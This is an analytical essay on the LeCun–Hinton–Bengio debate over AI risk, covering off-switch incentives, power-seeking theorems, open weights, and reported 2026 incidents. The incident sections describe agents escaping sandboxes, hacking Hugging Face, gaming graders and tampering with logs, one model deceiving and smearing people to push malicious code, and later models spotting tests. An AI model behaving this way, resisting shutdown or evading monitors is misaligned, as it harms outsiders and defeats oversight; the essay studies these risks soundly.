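A flawed objective does limited harm if people can switch the machine off and correct it. LeCun expects people to be able to do this because a machine will have no urge to resist. Hinton, Bengio and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who co-wrote the field's standard textbook, think a capable machine might resist even without such an urge, in order to finish its work.

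### Dominance as a product of evolution

In *Don't Fear the Terminator*, published in Scientific American in September 2019, LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate because the two went together in our history as violent primates. In their view, intelligence helps an animal get what it wants, as horns or claws do, but does not determine its goals. Animals have a survival instinct because of natural selection, which machines have not been through, so machines will have only the goals that people set for them.

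LeCun and Zador cited other clever animals as evidence. Female Asian elephants live in close cooperative groups without a clear hierarchy, and orangutans live mostly alone. They concluded that dominance is linked more to testosterone than to intelligence, and that the people who seek power are rarely the cleverest. LeCun told Griffiths the same thing in 2023, and said there were plenty of examples in international politics.

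This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that intelligence by itself brings a desire for power. But it shows only that evolution is one source of the drive to survive, and there may be others. The essay's own examples suggest another source, since even animals can seek dominance as a way of getting something else. Male elephants fight for it because only the strongest get to mate, and male orangutans sometimes fight over females. A species can also dominate another without wanting to. Orangutans are endangered largely because people clear their forests, usually with no wish to dominate them.

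### Control as a means to other ends

The opposing argument is instrumental convergence, which Steve Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed between 2008 and 2014. It holds that agents with very different goals are likely to pursue the same subgoals, such as staying switched on.

Bengio told Griffiths that an agent has to survive until it achieves its goal, so self-preservation is a useful subgoal. To survive and succeed, he said, it also needs to control its environment, which includes people, and it might do that by pleasing or fooling them. Ma reported that Hinton extended the argument in September 2026, saying that even a very benevolent superintelligence would push people aside, but only when its mission required it.

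LeCun and Zador's essay hardly touches this argument. When LeCun posted the essay on Facebook, the comments turned to it at once.

### The Facebook debate of 2019

*Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* records the exchange. Russell described a toy problem in which a robot's only reward comes from fetching coffee. There is some chance, however small, that a person nearby will switch the robot off, and the robot has a button that switches off the person. The best solution includes pressing the button, even though nobody has given the robot hatred, ambition or a survival instinct.

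LeCun made five replies.

1. Once the robot has delivered the coffee, it no longer has a reason to stay on.
2. Nobody sensible would give a superintelligent machine an open-ended objective without safeguard terms.
3. Competent designers would keep a way to add new terms when the machine misbehaved.
4. The machine would be open to physical attack. A virus is far less intelligent than a person and can still kill one.
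5. A second machine, built only to neutralise the first, would win if it had similar computing power, because specialised machines beat general ones.

The first reply holds for fetching coffee, but many useful tasks have no end. Another commenter, Elliot Olds, had given the example of an AI told to make as much money as possible on the stock market, which would lose future profits whenever someone switched it off. The fourth reply is weaker against software that can copy itself to other computers. The fifth reply requires a defender that is itself safe, and Bengio understood Russell to be worried that armed defenders could also have faulty objectives.

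Zador objected that killing people is a poor strategy for a robot that is not all-powerful, because people would retaliate. He added that an all-powerful robot could just put a force field around its off switch. Russell answered that a robot nobody can ever switch off is one of the outcomes he wants to avoid.

LeCun compared Russell's worry to warning that cars without brakes will kill people, which is true, but no one would build them that way. He said people need a way to change objectives quickly, and cited his employer, Facebook, which had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier and had more recently stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion. Russell replied that this proved his point, because able engineers had put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions of people. Both men had a point. Facebook did correct the mistake, but it was able to because its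 software could not resist.

LeCun also argued that instrumental subgoals are much weaker drives than hardwired ones, since otherwise orangutans would seek dominance. That may be true of animals, but not of the machine he later designed. Its planner adds up the predicted cost of each plan, so a subgoal's weight depends only on how much it lowers the total.

Bengio, acting as mediator, suggested that LeCun and Zador would be satisfied with a 99.9 percent chance of fixing the problem, while Russell would not accept the remaining risk. At the time, Bengio thought such machines were a long way off and that it was reasonable to expect a solution.

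### What an off switch is worth

Russell's example comes down to a short calculation. Suppose that finishing a task is worth R to the machine, and that failing to finish is worth nothing. With probability q, someone will switch the machine off before it finishes. If it leaves the switch alone, it can expect (1 − q)R. If it disables the switch, it gets R. Disabling the switch therefore gains it

R − (1 − q)R = qR

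With R = 100 and q = 0.01, the gain is only 1. But Russell's robot loses nothing by disabling the switch, so any gain is enough reason to do it. Survival has no value of its own in this calculation.

LeCun would add a penalty, P, for disabling the switch. The machine leaves the switch alone if P is greater than qR, its gain from disabling it. If R is 100, a penalty of 50 works while q is 0.2, because the gain is only 20, but it fails if q rises to 0.6. And q is likely to rise just when the machine has started doing something its owners dislike. Designers can solve this by making P greater than R, since q cannot exceed 1. The fix would be as easy as LeCun says if there were only one way to avoid a shutdown.

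But a machine can also avoid a shutdown without touching the switch. If some other action lowers the chance of a shutdown from q to q′, the machine gains (q − q′)R, and the penalty on that action has to be larger than that gain. The numbers in the table are invented, with R = 100 and q = 0.2.

| Action | Remaining chance of shutdown | Gain | Penalty | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disable the switch | 0 | 20 | 50 | −30 |
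| Start a copy on another computer | 0.02 | 18 | none | 18 |
| Persuade the operator that nothing is wrong | 0.05 | 15 | none | 15 |

The machine copies itself. If the designers then add a penalty of 50 for copying, it deceives the operator instead. They can't just penalise everything that makes a shutdown less likely, because doing the job well makes a shutdown less likely too. Training poses a similar difficulty. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) warns that if people punish the power-seeking they can see, they may end up rewarding discreet forms of it.

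Designers could instead compensate the machine for a shutdown. If it receives C when someone switches it off, disabling the switch gains it q(R − C), which is zero when C equals R. If C is less than R, the machine still has a reason to resist shutdown, and if C is greater, it has a reason to provoke people into switching it off.

Russell proposed building machines that are uncertain about what people want. Suppose a machine estimates an 80 percent chance that its plan is worth 10 to its owner and a 20 percent chance that it is worth −20. If the machine disables its off switch and goes ahead, the expected value is 8 − 4 = 4. If it lets its owner decide, and the owner stops the plan only if it is harmful, the expected value is 8, so the machine has a reason to keep the switch working.

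That reason weakens as the machine becomes more confident. At 99 percent confidence, going ahead regardless is worth 9.7, and leaving the switch to an owner who never makes a mistake is worth 9.9. If the owner mistakenly stops one good plan in twenty, leaving the owner the switch is worth only about 9.4, and the machine does better by disabling it. Russell's approach therefore needs a machine that stays uncertain, or an owner whose judgement is better than the machine's.

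### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Russell built his example to make a point, and Zador compared its solution to solving X + Y = 4 with 642 and −638, which is correct but not the natural answer. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019; final version 2021) examines how common such solutions are.

Their model has a finite number of states, each with a reward, and an agent that always takes the best possible route through them. Shutdown is a state the agent can never leave. Suppose the agent can settle permanently in shutdown, state A or state B, and their rewards are 1, 2 and 3 in some order. Shutdown has the highest reward in only two of the six possible orders, so the best policy avoids it in the other four. If the agent could settle in any of a thousand other states, shutdown would be best in only one in every 1,001 orders.

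Turner and colleagues proved a general version of this. Their result applies when one part of the environment contains a copy of all the options in another part. For any set of rewards, at least as many ways of reassigning them favour the part with more options as favour the other. They define power as the average value an agent could achieve across many possible goals. If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, a dead end has a power of 1/2, and a state from which the agent can settle in either of two places has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two random draws. In the video game Pac-Man, a player about to hit a ghost can reach thousands of lasting outcomes by turning away and only one by dying, so most reward functions favour staying alive, even those unrelated to the game's score.

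The proof assumes that the agent knows the exact state of its environment and acts perfectly. Turner and Prasad Tadepalli relaxed both assumptions in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), which covers any agent whose decisions depend on the expected utility of outcomes. But in the first paper, Turner and colleagues only conjectured the step from avoiding shutdown to taking resources from people. They also acknowledged that designers try to choose good rewards, so real rewards are not drawn at random.

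The philosopher David Thorstad builds on that gap in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), which distinguishes three claims: that power would help with many goals, that agents will therefore pursue it, and that they will pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. He writes that money would help with many of his own goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. The argument for existential risk depends on the third claim, and he thinks the theorems support at most the first.

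He makes three objections to the theorems. The first is that they mainly show that an agent will resist shutdown, which explains why a machine already trying to take over would be hard to stop, but not why it would try to take over.

Another objection concerns the theorem's reliance on counting states. Suppose engineers replace the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large closed network of harmless states in which the agent can only count sheep. If the network is big enough, the theorem implies that the agent does best by going there under most rewards. If real agents would tend to go there too, engineers have an easy way to make them safe. If they wouldn't, because a sensible agent would see that the sheep-counting states are much the same, then counting states is a poor guide to what agents do.

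Thorstad's remaining objection, which seems the most important, is that the number of possible reward functions that favour some behaviour is weak evidence of how likely training is to produce it. There are many more ways to harm an old lady than to help her across the road, but that does not make a well-raised person likely to harm her. Similarly, in deep learning, of the functions that fit a network's training examples, far more fail on new examples than succeed, yet training regularly finds ones that succeed.

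These objections weaken the theorems as a forecast, but Russell's calculation does not depend on counting. It applies to any machine that gives enough weight to finishing a task and lacks a strong enough reason not to disable its off switch. Whether real machines will be like that depends on how well people can instil scruples against disabling it.

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) takes a position between the two camps. Tarsney, a philosopher, treats an agent as more powerful when it can bring about a wider range of outcomes. He proves that on several definitions of power, an agent with unknown goals will tend to prefer more of it, but also that no such definition can rank every pair of options.

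Suppose an agent can choose between two ways of influencing which of ten outcomes occurs. The first lets it rule out any one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. The second lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to 25 percent, leaving the other nine at about 8 percent each. An agent that hates one outcome and likes the rest equally does better with the first option, which rules out the bad one. An agent that likes only one outcome does better with the second, which gives it a 25 percent chance of success instead of 11 percent. Someone who does not know the agent's goals cannot say which option it will choose.

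Tarsney thinks instrumental convergence may predict rather little in a world of many competing agents, where seeking power is risky and rules out things like a quiet private life. The exception is near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Nearly every agent in his model would want that, unless getting it required great sacrifice or the alternatives were already very good. Perhaps the cleverest people in LeCun's example seldom run for office because lesser kinds of power also demand great sacrifice, and no human has a realistic chance of the near-absolute kind. A superintelligent machine might have that chance.

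### Motives learned from human writing

LeCun says that machines will have only the drives people give them, but people can give a machine drives without meaning to. Developers train an LLM to predict text written by people who fear death, envy rivals and want promotion. The model has to represent their motives well enough to predict what they would write next. It can then act out those motives in situations like those where a human character would have them. The writers' drive to survive came from evolution, but the model can pick up the pattern from their writing without going through natural selection.

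Hinton told *60 Minutes* in October 2023 that models will be very good at manipulating people because they will have learned from every novel and from all of Machiavelli (Fortune, 2024). Knowing how to manipulate people is different from having a reason to do it, but the knowledge would help a machine that already had a reason.

The same writing also contains kindness and moral argument. Thorstad asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is some evidence against the idea that a capable machine must take its instructions literally. It is weaker evidence about how a model would act, since OpenAI's o3 had cheated and still gave the right answer when METR asked about it.

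Further training can also change the relative strength of the motives a model has learned. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* cites 2023 experiments in which language models fine-tuned to maximise a game's reward took the most power-seeking actions. Developers of agents now rely heavily on rewards for completed tasks, the kind of training most likely to produce a machine strongly motivated by reward.

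LeCun can avoid this difficulty if his own design replaces LLMs, because engineers would write its basic drives directly. But if he is wrong about LLMs and they remain in use, they will have drives that nobody explicitly selected.

### Whether progress will be gradual enough to correct

LeCun is also calm because he expects engineers to build superhuman AI gradually and correct it as they go. In the 2019 debate he added that machines would be easier to correct than people, because engineers can change a machine's objective directly, while society can influence a person only through education and law.

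Zador's point about retaliation shows that this misses the effect of a machine's strength. If r is the chance that an attempt to disable the switch fails and people shut the machine down, an attempt is worth (q − r)R to the machine. With R = 100 and q = 0.1, a weak machine with r = 0.5 cooperates because an attempt is worth −40. If a stronger machine has r = 0.05, the value rises to +5 and it resists. Both machines have the same objective, and every test of the weak one would have shown good behaviour.

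Real machines would judge their chances less exactly. Some would overestimate them, try to take control too early and get caught, which would give engineers the warning that LeCun expects. His argument therefore depends on how much time passes between the first clumsy attempts and the first successful one, and on whether developers use that time.

Bengio made much the same reply at the end of the 2019 debate. He wrote that mistakes were limited and local when the agents were individual people, but that more powerful agents can exploit a faulty objective more easily and do more damage, which leaves little time to react. By 2023 he was also worried about how slowly governments act. He told Griffiths that he would be concerned even if superhuman AI were 20 years away, because people had done so little about climate change over several decades.

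The pace of progress has favoured Bengio. LeCun told Griffiths that every exponential trend eventually levels off, but that he did not know when this one would, and that it had already lasted longer than expected. If the length of task that agents can finish doubles every 3.6 months, it grows about tenfold in a year. Aircraft engineers had decades to learn from jet engines that stayed about as dangerous as those they had already tested. AI progress can be smooth in LeCun's sense and still be too fast for people to make the necessary corrections in time.

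### Sutton's case for succession

In his 2025 interview with Patel, Sutton gave four reasons why he thinks succession by machines is inevitable. He said that no government or organisation represents humanity, so nobody can impose a single plan. He also said that researchers will work out how intelligence works, that they will not stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent agents will gain resources and power over time.

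The last of these is close to Hinton's view and contradicts LeCun's. LeCun wants machines to be subservient, while Sutton thinks people should prepare for successors and can choose to regard them as humanity's offspring. Those worried about AI risk would still define this succession as an existential catastrophe, but Sutton disputes that it would be bad.

Philosophers have defended similar conclusions. Thorstad lists three reasons to deny that a future without humanity would be a catastrophe: creating extra happy people may not make the world better, our descendants might suffer, and our replacements might be wiser and more numerous than we are. The first two concern people who do not exist yet, and don't justify killing the eight billion who do. Sutton could answer that succession need not be violent, and that people might have fewer children as machines took over more work.

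The appeal to wiser replacements depends on what the replacements are like. Tarsney mentions the standard example of an AI that turns all the matter in the solar system into paperclips, which would also be a successor but would give us no reason to be proud. Sutton's four steps don't rule it out, because they concern which agents gain power, not what those agents value. Parents can usually be proud of their children partly because they had years to influence them. Someone who hopes for good successors therefore needs what Russell and Bengio ask for, a reliable way to shape a machine's goals before it is too powerful to correct.

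## How each side reads the agent incidents of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents attacked outside targets during two tests of their hacking ability, one at OpenAI and one at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). LeCun has long expected engineers to learn from failures like these while machines are still weak enough to stop. Hinton and Bengio think the agents behaved much as the two men had warned. OpenAI, AISI and outside investigators have published enough detail to check both views.

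### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing an unreleased research model and GPT-5.6 Sol on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must find a flaw in software and write a program that exploits it. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI left off the safeguards it adds to its products. The agents worked in sandboxes, isolated environments meant to keep them off the open internet.

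Many agents looked for the answers instead of doing the tasks. OpenAI says in its August technical report that from 8 July these agents reached the internet through a flaw in an internal software service. They guessed that Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, might hold the answers, and broke into parts of its systems between 11 and 13 July. They ran their own code on 41 of its servers, took full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that the agents read 956 secrets stored on OpenAI's own systems.

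Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. It reported unauthorised access to some internal datasets and several credentials, and said it was still checking whether the attack had affected customers' data. OODA Loop's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reproduces the company's statement. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, contacted Hugging Face the next day and made a public disclosure on 21 July. It found no effect on its own customers' data.

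Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) explain in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices studying what the agents had done. About 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and roughly 700 of them attacked Hugging Face directly, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). Greenblatt (2026) wrote in a summary of the findings that the agents found a way to cheat on any ExploitGym task within four hours. They then spent days trying to make the scoring program accept the cheat, and some tried to tamper with logs. At least one agent refused to join in because it judged the activity malicious, according to a LessWrong page about the investigation,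 *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*. A commenter on that page criticised OpenAI for tightly restricting the investigators' access.

OpenAI had several warnings. Agents began leaving notes for one another in May. On 27 June an alert led staff to the ExploitGym agents, but the people on call advised that stopping the test was unnecessary. A week later the agents overloaded the software service and it went down. OpenAI found that the agents had taken control of the service. It closed the gaps it knew about and resumed testing on 7 July, but the next day the agents had a new message board.

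OpenAI published further notices on 5 and 11 September about incidents involving DSEwiki and RubyGems, a service that distributes software. Ma reported that OpenAI disclosed more hacks on 25 September, some of which happened after it had added safeguards in response to the July attack. Fortune reported in a headline that day that rogue OpenAI agents had also leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users.

### The British test of Mythos 5

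AISI's *Incident Report*, published on 4 August, covers 122 runs with seven models. The agents had to find a protected piece of data in a simulated computer network. AISI had given them internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters against hacking. It had not told them to leave outsiders alone or to avoid deceiving people, because it had not thought that models with safety training needed such instructions. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to conclude wrongly that it could not solve the exercise without going beyond its limits.

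Between 25 and 28 July, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations across 10 runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, according to the company's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it. A student at the University of Texas at Dallas warned the maintainer. The agent then tried to hide what it had done and used another false account to discredit the student, according to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent*. The maintainer refused the code. AISI ended all the runs within an hour of its first alert on 28 July. It found no evidence of real-world harm, but said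 that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented harm.

### LeCun's reading

LeCun told Forlini that incidents like the Hugging Face attack are "totally preventable". He said that the agents had done what people asked, that the sandboxes were "leaky and horribly designed", and that many AI laboratories don't understand cybersecurity.

OpenAI's record supports much of this. Its staff could have stopped the test in June, and the test was faulty. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 have never been solved by any model, and some of these may be impossible. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 22 percent of the total but 93 percent of those that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was nearly 50 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Agents that worked longer were also more likely to use the board. Better tasks and tighter time limits would probably have prevented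 much of the trouble.

In the British incident, AISI had opened the internet connection on purpose and no agent tried to break out, so a leaky sandbox does not explain what happened. Simon Willison, a software developer, gives an explanation closer to LeCun's general view. He found it "entirely unsurprising" that agents attacked real targets, given the open internet and the missing filters.

Whether an incident is preventable also depends on who has to prevent it. OpenAI had expert staff and six weeks of warnings, and it still failed. Some of the hacks it disclosed in September happened after the July attack had made security its most urgent problem. LeCun's argument that people will make AI safe has to hold for the engineers that companies actually employ, including any he would call bad.

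### Hinton's and Bengio's readings

Hinton cited the Hugging Face attack as an example of a machine mainly pursuing whatever goal people give it. He said that people told the agents to exploit a software flaw, and that the agents worked out how to cooperate and conspired to deceive the researchers about what they had done.

The investigators confirm that the agents cooperated and attempted deception. But OpenAI found that the agents were trying to fool the automatic graders, with little sign that they tried to fool human reviewers. None of the attempts it saw altered the logs its graders and monitors relied on. Hinton's account therefore overstates how far the agents plotted against the researchers. The British case is a better example of agents deceiving people, although the victims, a maintainer and a student, had no part in the test.

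Bengio interpreted the incidents in a blog post on 11 September, which JRJ's *本吉奥、辛顿分别就AI生存性风险发声* (2026) summarises. He thinks that AI systems can already hack and persuade well enough to do serious harm, and that recent events show they can plan over days or weeks. He also worries that the methods companies are using in response may hide the problem, because in effect they reward and select systems that cheat without being caught. He wants more research on monitoring what systems do, what they write while reasoning and what happens inside their networks.

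OpenAI's account of its training supports part of this. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a program that it was not allowed to see. It found a way to reach the original, copied it and received a reward. Another agent had to change the time shown on a social media post. It did this by taking control of the machine it was running on, and it also received a reward. OpenAI found that this kind of probing became more common during one training run that helped produce the research model. The grader checked only whether the task was finished, so training encouraged any method that worked.

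These cases show that agents gained from undetected cheating, but they don't yet show that OpenAI's later fixes taught agents to hide it. In a 2025 experiment by Baker and colleagues, a penalized model stopped writing down its plans but kept cheating, which is closer to what Bengio fears.

### Containment, instructions and intentions

Much of the disagreement comes from treating three questions as one: whether the containment failed, whether the agents followed their instructions, and whether they did what their developers wanted. A separate set of incidents helps to distinguish them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems after testers told them they were in a simulation with no internet access, although the testers had connected them to the internet by mistake.

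| Incident | Did containment fail? | Did the agents follow their instructions? | Did they do what their developers wanted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face | Yes | In part: they pursued the assigned results, but by looking for answers | No |
| Mythos 5 in AISI's test | No, the internet was open on purpose | In part: they pursued the assigned data, and nobody had ruled out deceiving people | No |
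| Claude models in Anthropic's four cases | Yes, through the testers' mistake | More nearly, since the testers had described everything as simulated | No |

LeCun said the agents did what people asked, which is roughly right as a claim about their instructions. He finds this reassuring because he thinks an obedient machine needs only clearer orders and a stronger sandbox. But Hinton's theory also starts from an agent that pursues the goal it was given. Such an agent acquires access, allies and cover because they help with the task, as the agents did in July. The evidence suggests that the agents were simply trying to finish their tasks, and neither man's argument requires them to have rebelled.

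AISI's exercise also shows why writing clearer orders is harder than it sounds. The agents had a list of targets they must not attack, but the maintainer was not on it, because nobody writing rules for a simulated exercise would think to list a stranger on the internet. Mythos 5 occasionally cited the omission as evidence that the maintainer was part of the exercise.

The two theories differ on what happens when people improve an agent's instructions. If LeCun is right, the agent should stop doing things people object to once it knows the facts and the rules. Under Hinton's theory, it may carry on even when it understands that people would object, because its task matters more to it.

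### What the replays found

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues tested this at AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). They summarised the record of the original run up to the point where Mythos 5 was about to submit the malicious code, so that the model could resume the task from there. They removed wording that described real people as simulated, then added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. A simulator without internet access produced the results of the agent's later actions.

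Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 runs that included all 16 additions. When the researchers questioned it directly after about four additions, it usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. When they added a section to the summary with an instruction not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

Both sides can find support in these results. A direct prohibition cut the attacks from 25 runs to 3, which suggests that clear orders prevent most attacks, as LeCun would expect. But without that order, the agent went ahead even when it could identify the attack as harmful to someone and outside its job. That fits Hinton's claim that understanding what people want does not make a machine prioritize it. The 3 attacks that occurred despite the prohibition also matter, although the sample is so small that the true failure rate could be between about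 3 and 31 percent.

LeCun could object that the prohibition appeared in a summary that also contained the agent's plan of attack, and that developers usually put such rules in the main instructions, where they might have more effect. OpenAI's follow-up test supports this objection. With the instructions and surrounding software that OpenAI uses for ChatGPT, its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than 100-fold.

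Even that may not be enough when many agents run at once. Suppose, for illustration, that misconduct falls from 10 percent of runs to 0.1 percent. Among 1,200 independent agents, the chance that at least one misbehaves is still

1 − 0.999^1200 ≈ 70 percent

In July one agent found 14 sets of Hugging Face credentials and posted them on the message board, where the other agents could use them. One agent's failure can therefore spread to agents that would not have started the attack themselves.

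Järviniemi and colleagues also examined how Mythos 5 justified its conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. They listed 15 kinds of bad argument, all favouring that conclusion. In 90 percent of its answers, the model cited a file that human programmers commonly keep for their AI assistants. In 12 percent, it treated the date, 2026, as a sign of a simulation, although the date was correct. The researchers call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training favoured whatever conclusions let the model finish its tasks, but they had too little information about the training to be sure.

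Bengio's problem is harder when an agent's reasoning leads it to treat its victim as imaginary. A monitor can catch a written plan to cheat, but such an agent may write nothing suspicious. Anthropic found that its own monitor would probably have missed one of its incidents for this reason.

### Evidence that would separate the readings

Agents have sometimes misbehaved on tasks that had nothing to do with hacking. On 8 May an OpenAI agent was filling in a spreadsheet that referred to files it could not open, and it tried to compromise the internal software service to get them. OpenAI also described a model that kept looking for ways to act outside its sandbox during a test in which it had to train a small language model. Earlier models had stopped when they hit such a barrier. These cases count against the view that agents attack only because people ask them to hack, as in the hacking tests,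 but they are too few to show how common the behaviour is.

Järviniemi's team ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises and counted how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Mythos 5 did so in 60 percent of runs, compared with 0.3 percent for Mythos 5.1 and zero for Opus 5.5, both later Anthropic models. If those numbers reflect how the models behave in real work, engineers corrected a serious fault within months, as LeCun says they can.

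But the later models were also much better at recognising that their conduct was being tested. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2 percent of runs. The researchers could not tell whether the later models had become safer or only better at spotting the test, an uncertainty one would expect from Bengio's argument.

OpenAI's models moved in the opposite direction. GPT-5.5 never attempted delivery, while GPT-5.6 Sol attempted it in 7 percent of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 32 percent. Astra concluded in 89 percent of its runs that the results it was seeing were fabricated, so it may have believed nobody could get hurt. But its actions were still outside the task, and a model can be wrong about what is real. OpenAI has found such reasoning about simulations in 0.76 percent of its internal traffic, where the work was real.

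The most informative evidence would come from long tasks that the models cannot tell apart from ordinary work, with clear limits and some goals that they cannot reach honestly. It would support LeCun's confidence in gradual correction if newer agents stopped and reported that they could not reach those goals, but Bengio would be right about the fixes if they behaved only when they suspected a test. Until those results exist, developers need to be able to withdraw a model that misbehaves. By the end of July OpenAI had shut down its research model and locked away the parameters, which it could do because nobody else had a copy.

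## Whether powerful models should be released with open weights

A developer can't withdraw a model, as OpenAI did in July, once it has published the weights. LeCun thinks developers should publish them anyway, because he fears a few companies owning all the powerful AI more than what people might do with their own copies. Bengio and Hinton think some models are too dangerous to give to everyone.

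### What a release changes

People use a closed model by sending text to the developer's computers. The developer can screen their requests for signs of hacking or work on biological weapons, and can close their accounts. Anyone who downloads an open model can run it without these controls. GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in August 2026, has 320 billion parameters, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. At two bytes each, the parameters take up 640 gigabytes, so a copy fits on a portable hard drive, though running the model takes expensive hardware.

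If the developer later finds a fault, it can publish a better version, but nobody has to switch to it. Users can also undo safety training. That training changes a model's parameters so that it refuses certain requests, and anyone who has the parameters can change them again. In 2023 Simon Lermen and colleagues reported doing this to Meta's largest Llama 2 chat model for less than $200. Researchers have since tried to build models that resist such changes. But according to *Media Monitor* (2026), MIT Technology Review reported in October 2026 on a new study which found that no current method withstands every kind of tampering.

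Honest users benefit from the same freedom. A hospital can run an open model on its own machines without sending patients' records to another company, and a university can retrain one for a language that large developers neglect. Open models are usually cheaper too. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, rivalled Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 as an agent and cost about half as much to run, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Safety researchers also need a model's parameters to read or alter its internal activity, as Li's team did with the Othello model, because a chat window doesn't give them access to it.

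An open model also helped Hugging Face, the victim of the July attack, analyse what OpenAI's agents had done. The company's questions about the attack had triggered the security filters on closed models.

### The Facebook exchange and Hinton's joke

LeCun and Bengio argued about whether to release powerful models with open weights on Facebook over a weekend in October 2023, drawing more than 150 comments, according to VentureBeat. LeCun, then at Meta, started the discussion with a post calling on the "silent majority" of AI scientists and engineers, those who believe in the technology's power and reliability, to speak up.

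Bengio answered that nobody yet understands how to design powerful AI that is safe, and that the world needs to invest heavily in safety and governance. He also questioned whether developers should open-source powerful systems, comparing the practice to freely handing out dangerous weapons.

LeCun replied that people should design AI to be safe instead of imagining catastrophes, and that a lot of money was already being spent on making it safe and reliable. He rejected the comparison with weapons, saying that people design AI to enhance human intelligence, not to cause harm. Jason Eisner, a computer scientist at Johns Hopkins University and Microsoft, defended the comparison. Bengio agreed with Eisner and added that people cannot reduce the risk to zero but can limit the harm by restricting access to powerful systems.

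Hinton made a similar comparison on X that autumn. He suggested open-sourcing nuclear weapons too, to make them safer, and wrote that this should be fine because the good guys would always have bigger ones than the bad guys. He was mocking LeCun's arguments that openness makes a technology safer and that well-meaning people will have the better AI.

LeCun's reply to Bengio was about what AI is for, which matters little to someone who wants to misuse it. A stronger objection would have been that most uses of AI are harmless, so restricting it sacrifices far more benefits than restricting weapons does. Nuclear weapons are also a poor comparison for some threats, because a model that finds a flaw in a program can help the program's owner fix it, while owning a bomb does not stop another bomb from destroying a city. Hinton's joke is therefore a fair argument only about threats that the same technology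 can't defend against.

### LeCun's fear of concentrated power

LeCun made his case for open models in a speech at the United Nations in June 2026. He said that people will soon get nearly all their information through AI. He argued that it would be "very dangerous" for cultural diversity, democracy and human rights if a few companies on the American West Coast and in China owned those systems. Most countries cannot afford to build leading models alone, so he sees shared open ones as the only solution. *For Most of the World, Open-Source AI Is the Only Way Forward* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026) reports that delegates from Morocco, Sierra Leone and Jamaica agreed.

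LeCun had a new example that month, when the United States was blocking foreigners from using Anthropic's Fable and Mythos 5 models. Kitson (2026) reported in *LeCun blasts Fable and Mythos bans* that LeCun, speaking at a trade fair in Paris, compared this to banning the printing press to keep people stupid. A foreign hospital or ministry that relied on a closed model could lose it overnight if Washington decided to cut it off, but nobody could take away a model it had already downloaded. Bengio worries about open weights because they can't be recalled, but for these users that is their main advantage.

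The fear is also relevant to existential risk, because if a small group used AI to gain permanent power, the rest of humanity would have lost control of its future. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, shares a version of this fear. In a company statement on 27 July 2026, he wrote that his main concern was that authoritarian governments might use more powerful AI to gain permanent military superiority or to repress their own people. But he thinks open weights are irrelevant to this danger, since the most dangerous model might be one that a government trains in secret, and publishing other models would not take it away. Openness therefore protects people better from dependence on a supplier than from whoever has the most powerful model.

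Users of open models still depend on the few organisations that can afford to train them, and those organisations can change their minds. Meta, LeCun's former employer, has changed its position several times. It released Llama 2 with open weights in July 2023, and a year later its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that open-source AI would be safer than the alternatives. In February 2025 Meta said that it would not release a system it judged to be high-risk until it had reduced the danger. That July Zuckerberg wrote that the company would have to be careful about what it chose to open-source. In July 2026 Meta nevertheless signed an industry letter urging Washington not to restrict open weights, though it has not promised to publish all of its own models.

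LeCun's answer to this dependence is Project Tapestry, a group of partners who would train a global model together. Each country or institution would train on its own cultural material and share only parameters with the others, so it wouldn't have to hand over the material. LeCun thinks such a model could surpass proprietary models.

### Which models Bengio would keep closed

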